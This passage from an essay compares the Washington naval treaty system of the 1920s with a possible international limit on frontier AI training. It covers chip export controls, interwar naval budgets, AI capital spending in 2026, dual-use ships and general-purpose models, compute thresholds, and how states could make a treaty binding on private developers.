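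Denying chips to China is also easier for the American government than accepting restraint. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales, whereas a mutual limit would stop American companies' training runs. As long as officials in Washington expect the controls to keep China behind, they have less reason to offer a limit that applies to both countries. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, China would help to keep chips from nonmembers. Japan's promise in 1922 was narrower, since the signatories could still build battleships for other countries if the ships stayed within the treaty limits.

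Another weakness of production controls is that existing chips keep working. If chip sales kept growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates, about 60 percent of all AI computing power at any time would have been sold within the previous twelve months (1 − 1/2.5). Stopping production would end this very fast expansion, but everyone would keep the chips they already had. The naval powers dealt with this problem by scrapping ships. Chips age faster than battleships because newer ones soon do the same work with less electricity, but a government that wanted to train a model in secret might accept the higher electricity cost.

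Chip factories would also decay less than the Sheffield armor plants did. TSMC's advanced production lines make processors for phones and personal computers, and that work would keep the machines and engineers busy during a halt in AI chips. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging depend more on AI, so capacity there might decline. Apart from those steps, a country that left the agreement could resume production quickly, without the long delay Britain faced in the 1930s.

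### Whether Chinese self-sufficiency would help or hurt

If China could make all the chips it needed, denying it chips would no longer work, and monitoring would become harder. Inspectors can now count many of the world's advanced chips at a few plants outside China. They would then need regular access to Chinese factories, and the Chinese government might build undeclared ones. Companies dislike such access even when the inspectors come from their own government. When Hadfields and Firth, another shell maker, renewed their contracts with the Admiralty in 1926, they were reluctant to let British government inspectors into the workshops where they hardened shells. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait to make an agreement.

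But self-sufficiency would also give China more to bargain with. A government that needs its rival's permission to get chips has less production to give up and may fear that a treaty would make its dependence permanent. American officials would also find a mutual limit more attractive if they no longer believed that export controls could hold China back. Ahn suspects that China publicizes its EUV prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies to lift their restrictions. If so, China is already using the prospect of self-sufficiency as a bargaining tool.

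The Japanese case only partly supports this argument. Japan accepted less than equality in 1922 because it expected to lose a building race. In 1934 it could still build its own ships, but it would no longer accept the ratio. China would most closely resemble the Japan of 1921 if it no longer feared being cut off but did not expect to overtake the United States. With five lithography machines a year and no working EUV machine, it probably hasn't reached that point. If China moves well past that point and expects to win, it will be able to offer a reciprocal limit but may not want one.

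A bargain may therefore become more likely for a time as Chinese production grows, even as verification becomes harder. Negotiators could ease this conflict by agreeing on access to Chinese factories early, while there are still few of them and China still wants foreign chips and machines. The January export rule already contains some of the necessary procedures. It requires exporters to report how many chips they have shipped to American customers and to submit samples for testing, but only the American government receives those reports. In a reciprocal version, China would also see the American figures and report its own production in return.

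## Government debt after 1918 and private investment in AI

In 1921 the three main naval powers could make their own armor and guns, but all three governments were under pressure to stop paying for them. Japan was running short of money. Britain had heavy debts and chose to cut spending, while the United States could easily have afforded to keep building.

### Japan's naval budget

The National Interest puts Japan's naval budget at 85 million yen in 1915 and 484 million in 1921. Navy General Board, a naval history website, gives nearly the same figures, starting from 83 million in 1914. Both say the navy took about a third of the national budget in 1921. In January of that year, the opposition politician Hamaguchi complained in parliament that the army and navy would together take 760 million yen of a budget of 1,560 million, more than the government raised in taxes. The navy's 484 million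 yen is 31 percent of that budget, which is consistent with the share both sources give.

Economic research supports the navy's total. O'Neil (2003), in *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure*, estimates that Japan spent 314 million yen on naval equipment and aircraft in 1921, excluding pay, fuel and other running costs. His figures imply that all defense spending came to about 7 percent of gross national product, a measure of the whole economy. *Naval Policy*, a press cable of March 1921, therefore wrongly reported that Japan spent a third of its "national income" on its navy. The correspondent had probably confused the government's income with the country's.

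Japan's economy was about 9 percent the size of the American one at exchange rates, and about 18 percent when measured by what money could buy at home. O'Neil prefers exchange rates for comparing military potential, because wars consume the kinds of manufactured goods and raw materials that countries trade. By either measure, Japan was trying to match sixteen American capital ships with a far smaller economy. Admiral Katō, the navy minister, complained that the country's wealth had not grown in proportion to naval spending and that he was at his "wit's end."

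The role of the postwar slump is less certain. The National Interest says the Japanese economy shrank by more than 8 percent in 1921, but O'Neil's figures show it growing that year and shrinking by 8 percent in 1922. If O'Neil is right, the cost of the fleet mattered more to Japan's decision than the slump did. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became prime minister after Hara's assassination, wanted the savings because he hoped to spend more on infrastructure and education.

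### British debt and the Geddes cuts

Britain's public debt rose from 150 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1921 to 180 percent in 1923, according to figures by the economists Chick and Pettifor in *Austerity and Empire* (Naked Capitalism, 2010). The government borrowed little more in that time, but falling prices and incomes made its debt of nearly £8 billion harder to service. The interest was about a million pounds a day, according to Navy General Board.

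Battleships were a small expense compared with this debt. The navy's draft budget for 1922–23 included £11.8 million for the four battlecruisers that Britain had ordered and then suspended, which was less than two weeks' interest on the debt. But the government could not cut its interest payments without breaking its promises to lenders, so it looked for savings everywhere else.

The government's 1919 instruction to plan for a decade without a great war became known as the Ten Year Rule. The navy was already shrinking fast as it sent its wartime sailors home, from a strength of 407,317 at the Armistice to at most 136,000 for 1920–21 (Hansard, 1920). The rule did not set how much a peacetime navy should cost. For 1922–23 the Admiralty asked for £81.2 million, compared with £46.3 million in 1913–14, though much of the increase came from higher prices.

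In 1921 the government asked a committee under Sir Eric Geddes, a businessman and former minister, to find large savings. The secret interim report of the Committee on National Expenditure (1921) said the Admiralty's plans took too little account of the ten years of peace it had been told to expect. Geddes wanted to cut £21 million from the navy's draft budget, but left the four battlecruisers out of his cuts because the Washington conference might decide their future.

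The Admiralty also offered £21 million. According to Hansard (1922), about £11 million of this came from the conference and from buying less oil. A minister told Parliament in March 1922 that the cuts were possible only because of the conference, and that without it Britain would have had to spend more. He was defending the cuts to members who worried about naval strength, so he had a reason to credit the treaty. But Geddes's decision to leave out the battlecruisers supports his claim. Britain could reduce crews and stores by itself, but the number of new capital ships it needed depended on what its rivals built. The final naval budget was £64.9 million, based on the reduction that Hansard (1922) records in May.

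### American wealth and a reluctant Congress

The United States also had a slump, but it was short. Navy General Board reports a 17 percent fall in GDP over fourteen months. O'Neil's yearly figures, adjusted for falling prices, show that the economy shrank by less than 4 percent in 1921 and by 1923 was 18 percent larger than in 1920. The government could have paid for the ships, but Congress failed to approve further money for the 1916 program in December 1920, a month after voters elected Harding on a promise to cut spending.

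O'Neil's figures show how differently the burden fell on the two countries:

| | 1921 | 1924 | 1931 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: all defense spending, share of GNP | 7.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Japan: naval equipment and aircraft, million yen | 314 | 132 | 113 | 327 |
| United States: all defense spending, share of GNP | 3.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

(The American figure for 1921 probably still includes some costs of winding down the war.)

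### Why the richest country also had to want to stop

If Japan alone had been short of money, the United States could have kept building until Japan gave up. It would have had no financial reason to scrap its own ships.

In an invented example, another year of building costs each of two countries 10, and either would lose 15 by falling behind. Neither stops alone, because it would save 10 and lose 15. If they stop together, each saves 10 and loses nothing. But if one country is so rich that the expense matters to it only as much as a loss of 2, and it expects to gain 5 by pulling ahead, it would rather race. The United States was rich enough to be in this position in 1921, but Congress objected to the expense as strongly as a poorer country might have.

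All three governments kept paying for types of ship that the Washington treaty did not limit in number. *Depression and Recession*, an article in the Naval Review, counts 24 cruisers and 65 destroyers that Britain commissioned between 1926 and 1936, despite serious economic difficulties. The governments therefore still had money to spend, but they were unwilling to pay for a battleship race that none of them wanted. The treaty let them avoid one without falling behind.

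### How the Depression first helped and then hurt

The gold standard may have done more than the Depression to make Japan want the London agreement of April 1930. Japan had returned to the gold standard that January, fixing the yen's value in gold at its prewar level. To keep it there, the government had to hold down spending, which gave it a good reason to accept limits on cruisers. The Depression had already begun, but the worst of it came after the agreement. Raw silk, an important Japanese export, had sold in New York for about $5 a pound through 1929. It fell to half that by the end of 1930 and eventually to about $1.25.

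Japan left the gold standard in December 1931. Takahashi, now finance minister, tried to revive the economy with looser government spending and easier credit. Annual spending on naval equipment and aircraft nearly tripled between 1931 and 1935. Takahashi later tried to hold military budgets down, and rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

Other countries also stopped treating hard times as a reason to disarm. In 1933 President Roosevelt put $238 million of public-works money into new warships, including the aircraft carriers *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*. The ships fitted within the treaty limits, and building them gave work to shipyards and steelmakers. Britain cancelled the Ten Year Rule in 1932, according to Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, the official British history. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* names the Depression as a major cause of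 the treaty system's breakdown.

A slump can therefore push governments in either direction, depending on how they expect to end it.

### Who pays for AI

Taxpayers paid for battleships and earned nothing from them. Private companies pay for most AI data centers and expect to make a profit.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates. (Capital investments are purchases of long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips.) Their forecasts for the whole year were:

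| Company | 2026 forecast, October |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

A wider estimate by the data company FactSet, which includes some leases and customer prepayments, is nearly $800 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Not all of this money goes to AI, since Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. The four companies' total equals more than 2 percent of American GDP. In 1924 the US government spent less than half that share of GDP on its army and navy combined.

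Some of the spending is already bringing in revenue. Microsoft's Azure, which rents computing power to other companies, had third-quarter revenue of $33.2 billion, up 48 percent from a year earlier, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the companies' results.

AI developers also raise money directly from investors. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, selling shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The initial proceeds were a record, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX's June offering eventually raised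 more, $85.7 billion, after its banks sold additional shares.

Investors who pay such prices are counting on much larger future profits, probably from more capable models. A ten-year halt to frontier training would destroy much of what they paid for, whereas the naval building holiday saved taxpayers money.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors have also shown doubts about these plans. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion in market value after its October results, InternetUA reports. Its advertising revenue had grown at the slowest rate in five quarters, and growth in Amazon's advertising and online shops had slowed too. These older businesses help pay for the data centers, but the companies are also increasingly borrowing or selling shares, so a loss of investor confidence would affect their plans more.

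Larger falls followed. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

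The boom could reverse, but there is little sign yet that falling share prices have slowed construction. Between July and October, the upper end of the four companies' combined forecast fell by only $5 billion. Fitzgerald attributes Microsoft's cut to late deliveries by its suppliers, while Meta raised the lower end of its range. These forecasts came before share prices fell in November, but Anthropic raised its $81 billion two weeks after the Nasdaq's one-day fall, so investors still had plenty of money for AI.

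### Whether a crash would recreate the conditions of 1921

A crash might not make companies and governments as eager to stop as the naval powers were. A navy that cancelled a battleship saved the rest of its cost, but an AI company that stops improving its models may lose customers.

Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from its models and spends $30 billion training the next one. If it alone stops training new models, it saves $30 billion but loses $35 billion of revenue to competitors with better models. If all its competitors stop too, it might lose only $5 billion and come out $25 billion ahead. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI companies, like the naval powers, could have an interest in a joint halt, as long as they could keep selling their existing models. A crash might strengthen this interest by making investors more anxious for immediate profits.

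The example leaves out future growth, which is much of what shareholders are paying for. It also leaves out chipmakers and builders, who would lose sales and save nothing. Competition law makes it risky for rival companies to agree among themselves to hold back new products, so they would probably need a government to arrange the halt.

A crash would also leave existing chips in place. Their owners could not recover what they had already spent, so they would keep using the chips as long as revenue covered electricity, staff and other running costs. If an owner went bankrupt, someone else could buy its chips cheaply. A crash could therefore slow the growth of computing power without reducing the amount available.

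China might not feel the same pressure, either. A fall in American share prices would hurt American companies most directly, and China's government, which wants to narrow the American lead, might see it as an opportunity. It would have more reason to agree to a limit if its own developers were also running out of money, or if it were tired of paying for them.

Finally, governments might replace the lost investment, as Roosevelt replaced lost private work with orders for warships. Treasury Secretary Bessent has argued that American laboratories must keep their lead for the country's security, which would give the US government an obvious argument for rescuing them. Replacing even a tenth of the four companies' planned spending would cost more than $70 billion a year. Congress would have to defend that expense to voters and could refuse to renew it. A rescue would keep the AI race going at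 first, but it might eventually create the kind of budget pressure that helped end the naval race.

### Signs of which way a crash would go

Share prices alone would not show whether a crash was making an agreement more likely. These developments would be more informative:

| Possible outcome | Early signs | Closest naval case |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary slowdown | Companies postpone data centers while revenue from AI keeps growing | None |
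| Fewer, stronger companies | Bankrupt companies sell their chips and the buyers keep using them | Mergers among British armor makers |
| Government rescue | Public loans, guarantees or large orders for computing power | American warships as public works in 1933 |
| Agreement to stop | The United States and China both cut spending and offer limits on their own training | Washington in 1921 |

The large companies' investment forecasts for 2027 will be the first useful evidence. If they cut their plans while revenue keeps rising, they will probably resume building once money is easier to raise. Falling revenue would matter more, because they would have less to lose by stopping. If the US government did rescue an AI company, the conditions it attached would show what it wanted. A requirement to train larger models would mean that the government had joined the race as a customer. A cap on training,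 offered to China on the same terms, would be much closer to what Hughes proposed.

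## Civilian ships, converted hulls and general-purpose AI

Private investors fund AI because businesses and ordinary people buy it, whereas only a government would buy a battleship. HMS Hood, for example, needed a crew of more than a thousand and had almost no room for cargo, and armor made up about a third of its weight. When the powers scrapped their capital ships, some civilians lost their jobs, but civilians did not lose any product or service they used.

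Some civilian ships could be converted for military use. Britain and Germany armed passenger liners in the First World War, and in the 1930s Japan prepared to turn liners into aircraft carriers. The naval powers had foreseen part of this problem in 1922.

### What the treaty allowed

Article XIV of the Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, barred peacetime preparations in merchant ships "for the installation of warlike armaments," except for stiffening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. Light cruisers carried guns of that size, so a liner could become a slow, unarmored substitute for one soon after a war began. Its owner could not prepare it in peacetime for the 8-inch guns of a heavy cruiser.

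The clause did not limit how useful a merchant ship could be in war. A company could build any number of liners, of any size and speed, even though an army needs speed and passenger space in a troopship. The powers banned only preparations that had no commercial purpose, which is probably why the clause cost shipowners so little.

The treaty also let each signatory convert two ships it would otherwise have had to scrap into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The limit for any other carrier was 27,000 tons. The stated reason was to save money. The United States used the unfinished battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in 1923, so it converted the battleship *Kaga* instead. All four entered service in 1927 and 1928.

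The converted carriers counted toward the ceilings on carrier tonnage, so the conversions were not a loophole. The US Navy stretched the rules by adding about 3,000 tons to each of its two conversions under a clause about protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack. The bigger problem was that nobody in 1922 knew how much carriers would matter. The treaty classed every carrier then in existence as "experimental." In December 1941, the Japanese conversions *Akagi* and *Kaga* were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

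Scher and colleagues' draft agreement carries a similar risk for AI, because it lets owners keep their chips and use them to run existing models. If running models advances AI more than the drafters expect, the agreement will have left owners with the most important equipment.

### Merchant ships with naval features

The Japanese navy could influence the design of merchant ships cheaply. In 1934 McClintock, an American vice consul in Kobe, reported in *The Strategical Value of Japan's New Merchant Fleet* that the navy had paid most of the companies in a 1932 building program an extra 5 yen per gross ton (a measure of a ship's volume) for meeting its requirements for speed, range, tank capacity and gun mountings. A fast cargo ship then cost about 250 yen per ton to build, so the bonus was about 2 percent of the price.

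McClintock, the vice consul, went aboard some of the new freighters and found two gun placements on each. These did not alarm him, since subsidized American merchant ships had them too, and dockworkers in American ports could easily check the Japanese ones. The new freighters' speed and carrying capacity seemed much more important to him.

One company, Mitsui, apparently refused the bonus because it did not want obligations to the navy. Its new freighters were simply built as good merchant ships, but they could make 18½ knots and had ample tank space, so they met every naval requirement except the gun placements.

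### Ships designed to become carriers

Between 1933 and 1936, with most of its 81,000-ton carrier allowance already used, Japan laid down five naval support ships that it could later convert into light carriers. Three were submarine tenders, which supply and repair submarines, and two were seaplane carriers. The merchant-ship clause did not cover naval vessels, and none of the five counted as a carrier until it had a deck that aircraft could land on.

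Japan's subsidized liners came after the treaty limits had lapsed. In May 1937 the Dominion's *Government Subsidy* reported that the Japanese government would pay nearly £2 million toward passenger liners over four years. *Ships for Japan*, a 1938 New Zealand newspaper article, described plans for two 26,000-ton liners on the route to California, whose owners hoped to profit from traffic for the 1940 Olympics. These were almost certainly the *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*. The navy paid 60 percent of their cost, and designers gave them stronger main decks, tanks for aviation fuel, and more height between decks so that shipyards could later fit hangars and aircraft elevators. The company wanted a top speed of 24 knots to save fuel and the navy wanted 25.5, so they agreed to install the more powerful engines and run them at no more than 80 percent of full power in peacetime.

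If the Washington treaty had still been in force, these features would almost certainly have broken its merchant-ship clause, since a passenger ship has no need for a tank of aviation fuel.

| Carrier | Built as | Time to convert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shōhō* | Submarine tender | About a year | Sunk in its first battle, May 1942 |
| *Ryūhō* | Submarine tender | 11 months (3 planned) | Slow and weakly built, used mostly for training and transport |
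| *Chitose* | Seaplane carrier | About 10 months | Sunk in October 1944 |
| *Jun'yō* | Liner *Kashiwara Maru* | 15 months from purchase | Carried 54 aircraft and survived the war |
| *Hiyō* | Liner *Izumo Maru* | Almost 18 months from purchase | Missed a major battle because of engine trouble |
| *Taiyō* and two sisters | Liners | About half a year or less | Only 21 knots, used mostly to ferry aircraft |

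The five auxiliaries gave Japan a head start on wartime expansion but did not change the balance of carriers while the treaties were in force. On paper, the evasion was serious. As carriers, the ships displaced about 61,000 tons, three-quarters of Japan's carrier ceiling, and could operate some 150 aircraft. But the first did not enter service as a carrier until December 1940, four years after the limits ended, and most were not ready until well into the war.

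The conversions did little to weaken the limits on capital ships, because a liner could not become a battleship. It lacked the armor and heavy guns, which took years to make. Even turning one into a carrier was expensive. The navy paid 48.3 million yen for the two big liners and budgeted another 65.9 million to convert them and equip them with weapons and aircraft.

Foreign governments followed Japanese shipping closely, though within limits. The American consul in Kobe had standing orders to report on it every month, but the State Department was reluctant to have consuls everywhere track Japanese vessels, because the effort would become public and damage relations. Conversions could also escape notice. In June 1943, *Submarine Tenders* (1943), by the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, still listed the *Taigei* as a 10,000-ton tender with a top speed of 20 knots, although it had been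 the carrier *Ryūhō* for seven months.

### Why civilian and military AI are harder to separate

A shipyard needed months to convert a hull, and the result was usually worse than a purpose-built warship. A general-purpose AI model that sorts a company's customer complaints can sort intercepted messages once it has new instructions, and being able to do both jobs does not make it worse at either.

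Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that this puts rival states in a difficult position. (GPT here also stands for "general-purpose technology.") General-purpose models raise civilian productivity and military strength together, so every government will want them throughout its economy, and its rivals will struggle to judge what they are for. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, takes up Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability but applies it separately to each stage of a model's development:

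- The inputs are data, algorithms and compute. The same cluster can simulate the climate or a military campaign.
- A finished model's abilities also carry over. One trained to help with medical diagnosis could help decide which wounded soldiers to treat first.
- Developers then build the model into a product. Software that plans commercial deliveries could plan military supplies.
- The last stage is deployment, where company policies and government rules determine who may use the product and for what.

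Hickey lists the costs of converting general-purpose AI to military use: military research, testing under combat conditions, connecting models to weapons, and making them work with existing defense systems. But most of this work goes into the equipment and software around the model, so a limit on the model itself would affect civilian and military users alike.

Armed forces already use AI models that companies developed for the general public. In 2024, researchers at institutes including China's Academy of Military Science described a military intelligence chatbot built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to stop them. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which sell models to the public. Hickey mentions trials of two products for assessing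 and planning battles, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP. Any business can download the Zhipu model that turned Firefox security fixes into attacks in 2026.

An AI company that turns down every military contract will still produce something of military value if its model is good at programming and planning. Its closest naval parallel is Mitsui. The naval powers could ban gun mountings on civilian ships, which served no commercial purpose, but a general-purpose model has few such features. Governments could prohibit training on targeting data or secret military records, but a capable model can often work with such material when a user supplies it later.

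### What a limit would cost civilians

The building holiday mainly hurt shipbuilding and armor towns, and nobody outside the industry had to give up a product. Part of the cost was the British subsidies to four armor makers, which came to about £262,000 in a year, roughly 2 percent of what the navy's draft budget for 1922–23 had set aside for the four battlecruisers. Unemployed shipbuilders had much larger losses, which this figure leaves out.

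If frontier training halted, people would keep the models they have but lose the improvements that new models would have brought, and these losses would accumulate. Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by more than a factor of ten, so the table uses three invented rates. It assumes that new models would otherwise have enlarged a $31 trillion economy, about the size of America's, by the same amount each year.

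| Growth lost each year | Loss in the first year | Loss in the tenth year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $31 billion | $310 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 0.5% | $155 billion | $1.6 trillion | $8.5 trillion |
| 1% | $310 billion | $3.1 trillion | $17 trillion |

Even the first row is a large sum for civilians to give up. The table leaves out medical advances and anything else not counted in output, as well as the harm a halt is meant to prevent. Japan's defense spending, by contrast, fell sharply after the Washington conference, which left more money for everything else.

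In 1922, a government that doubted its rivals would keep to the naval treaty could tell voters that the treaty was saving money in the meantime. A government that halted AI development would instead have to justify growing losses by pointing to a disaster that had not happened.

### Limiting only the most capable systems

One answer is to limit only the most capable systems. Most people don't need the best model. Airbnb and DoorDash chose open-weight models for some of their work, even though the best open models trail the frontier by about three months. If businesses accept that delay voluntarily, a limit that held everyone back by a few months would probably do them little harm. The heavy losses in the table come from keeping the limit in place for years.

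Lawmakers have already drawn lines of this kind using training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Both laws require developers to take steps such as assessing or reporting risks, but neither bans the models. Scher and colleagues propose banning training above 10²⁴. The highest of these thresholds is 100 times the lowest, partly because they serve different purposes and partly because no technical feature marks where ordinary AI ends.

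The naval powers had an easier boundary to draw. Their limit for a cruiser was 10,000 tons, and the lightest capital ship that any of the three main navies kept was 20,000 tons. Few ships fell between the two and nobody was building more, so a line through the middle of the gap affected very little. AI has no such gap, because existing models are spread across the whole range from below 10²⁴ FLOP to the largest training runs.

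Japan's carrier *Ryūjō* blurred the naval boundary, as the heavily armed *Deutschland* did. The Washington treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons to keep it outside the country's carrier quota. The London treaty closed that gap in 1930 by counting carriers of any size. AI developers would have the same reason to train models just below a threshold and then improve them by methods that the threshold didn't count.

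Algorithmic progress would weaken a compute threshold much faster than clever ship design weakened the naval limits. Suppose governments want to stop anyone from training a model more capable than today's methods produce with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, they would have to lower the threshold to about 10²⁴ FLOP after four years. If it falls tenfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would have to do so after two. DeepSeek-V3 was already above that level in 2024, so a rule that at first covered a few laboratories would then cover many developers of ordinary commercial models.

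If governments left the threshold where it was, civilians would keep their freedom but the limit would stop working. Banning research into better methods would slow the problem but would require a much more intrusive agreement.

Governments could also test finished models and restrict those with dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. This addresses their concern more directly, and a model that was only good at translation could pass whatever its size. But the developer would have to train the model before anyone could test it, and someone might copy it in the meantime. Many useful abilities are also dangerous. For example, a programmer repairing a security flaw needs a model that understands how to attack it.

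### Limiting specific uses

A ban on particular military uses would barely affect civilians. Lamberth and Scharre describe the international ban on blinding lasers as a successful example. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat and sets no limit on a laser's power, so surgeons and factories could keep using theirs. States also agreed to it before armies depended on such weapons. Hickey likewise suggests red lines for military competition and limits on specific weapon platforms, drawing on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

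The laser ban would be hard to copy for AI for two reasons. Blinding lasers had little military value, so states gave up little by banning them. The ban also depends on what a weapon's designers intended it to do, which is often evident from the hardware. The intended use of a general-purpose model may instead be described in a page of instructions that the user can delete.

Lamberth and Scharre also find that states have generally kept to complete bans in wartime better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons could be complete, but a rule that lets AI pick out targets but not approve them could easily erode in a war, when commanders are in a hurry. Neither rule would slow the development of frontier AI, so they would better suit governments that fear a particular accident than those that want to stop the race.

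Of these options, only a compute threshold would both restrain frontier development and spare most civilian users at the start. Governments could define one now, and it would probably separate frontier from ordinary AI reasonably well for two to four years. After that, they would have to choose between a weaker limit and one that burdens more civilian users. In 1922 the naval powers planned to review their limits after about eight years, which would be far too long for AI. At the slower of the two rates above, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time. Members of an AI agreement would therefore need to review the threshold every year, and they would need a rule for what happens if they cannot agree on a new one.

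## Whether governments can bind the builders

Two governments could agree on a compute threshold, but companies would not have to obey it until domestic law required them to. The naval powers had much less trouble binding shipyards, because they were the customers.

### How a customer stops a shipyard

In 1921 four navy yards and three private ones were building capital ships for the United States. The navy could order its own yards to stop work and could suspend its contracts with the private ones. It stopped work on the *Washington*, at a private yard in New Jersey, on 8 February 1922, two days after the powers signed the treaty. The Senate did not consent to the treaty until 29 March, and it entered into force in August 1923, according to Foreign Relations of the United States. The navy had stopped building the ship eighteen months before the treaty obliged it to.

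A private yard could hardly keep building a battleship without a government order, because it would have had to finance the ship itself and find another navy to buy it. Britain cancelled its four suspended battlecruisers in February 1922. The two battleships the treaty allowed it to build went to Armstrong and Cammell Laird, neither of which had been due to build a battlecruiser hull.

The government had to compensate builders when it cancelled their orders, but not for everything they had hoped to earn. In *Russell Motor Car Co. v. United States* (1923), a case about munitions orders cancelled after the Armistice, the Supreme Court held that the supplier was not owed the profit it had expected on unfinished work. Taxpayers lost the money already spent on the scrapped ships, but much of it had paid builders for work they had done.

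Governments could comply with the naval treaties' holiday on battleship construction by doing nothing, because a navy could not lay down a new battleship until the legislature voted the money. The holiday therefore survived several changes of government in London and Washington without anyone having to renew it. AI companies, by contrast, already have the chips and the money, and will keep training larger models unless a government acts to prevent it.

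### Orders from abroad

A private yard could still build for someone else after a navy cancelled its own orders. The treaty's ban on oversize capital ships therefore covered any ship "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a signatory, and its limits on aircraft carriers and cruisers used the same wording.

Besides the ban on selling or giving away warships, further clauses dealt with foreign customers:

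- Ships for nonmembers had to respect the same limits on weight and guns. A nonmember could not have one of the 33,000-ton carriers that the signatories allowed themselves.
- A signatory whose yards took a foreign warship order had to tell the others promptly when the builder signed the contract and when it laid the keel, and give the ship's dimensions.
- In wartime, a signatory could not take over a warship that its yards were building for another country. Britain had done this in 1914 with two battleships for the Ottoman Empire.

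Without the wartime clause, a government could have evaded the treaty limits by letting its yards build extra battleships for a friendly country and seizing them when war began.

Ratification alone could not bind a British shipbuilder with a foreign order, so Parliament passed the Treaties of Washington Act in 1922, which made it an offense to build a warship without an Admiralty license. Even the naval powers needed some of the legal controls that an AI agreement would need, but only for warships they had not ordered themselves.

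### The longer chain for AI

With AI, nearly all the work falls into that last category. A limit would have to pass through five steps:

1. Governments agree on it in a treaty.
2. Each country's legislature makes it law.
3. An agency licenses large training runs or requires developers to report them.
4. Inspectors check what developers are doing.
5. The agency or a court stops violators and punishes them.

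If each step had an independent 90 percent chance of working, all five would work only 59 percent of the time.

Binding private companies to a treaty also takes time. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997. Congress passed the law applying it to private companies in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued regulations at the end of 1999, and international inspectors began visiting American commercial plants in 2000. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

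Legislators can weaken a treaty when they write it into law. The 1998 US act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

A new government can also remove a duty. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress.

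Companies can move restricted work abroad. The Treaty of Versailles banned German submarines, so in 1922 German shipbuilders set up a design office in the Netherlands. Yards in Finland and Spain built submarines to its designs, and one Finnish boat became the prototype for a class that Germany began building in 1935. An AI developer could relocate much faster by having a foreign subsidiary rent a data center. The American chip rule of November 2026 is one response, covering data centers that Chinese companies use anywhere in the world. But it relies on chip suppliers, so it would be harder to enforce against a company that already owned its hardware abroad.

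Trade secrets are another weak point. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the US government could owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to protect. An AI law would need clear rules on what inspectors may keep and pass on, especially if some inspectors work for a rival state.

### The law in late 2026

None of the main jurisdictions limits how large a model a company may train.

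| | Main rules for frontier developers | What can happen to a violator |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Voluntary accord on safety controls; licenses for exporting chips | Nothing under the accord; penalties for illegal exports |
| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union | Report models above 10²⁵ FLOP; assess and reduce their risks | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the European market |
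| China | Security assessment and registration for many public services | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the federal accord, a one-page document, at the White House on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding." Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws.

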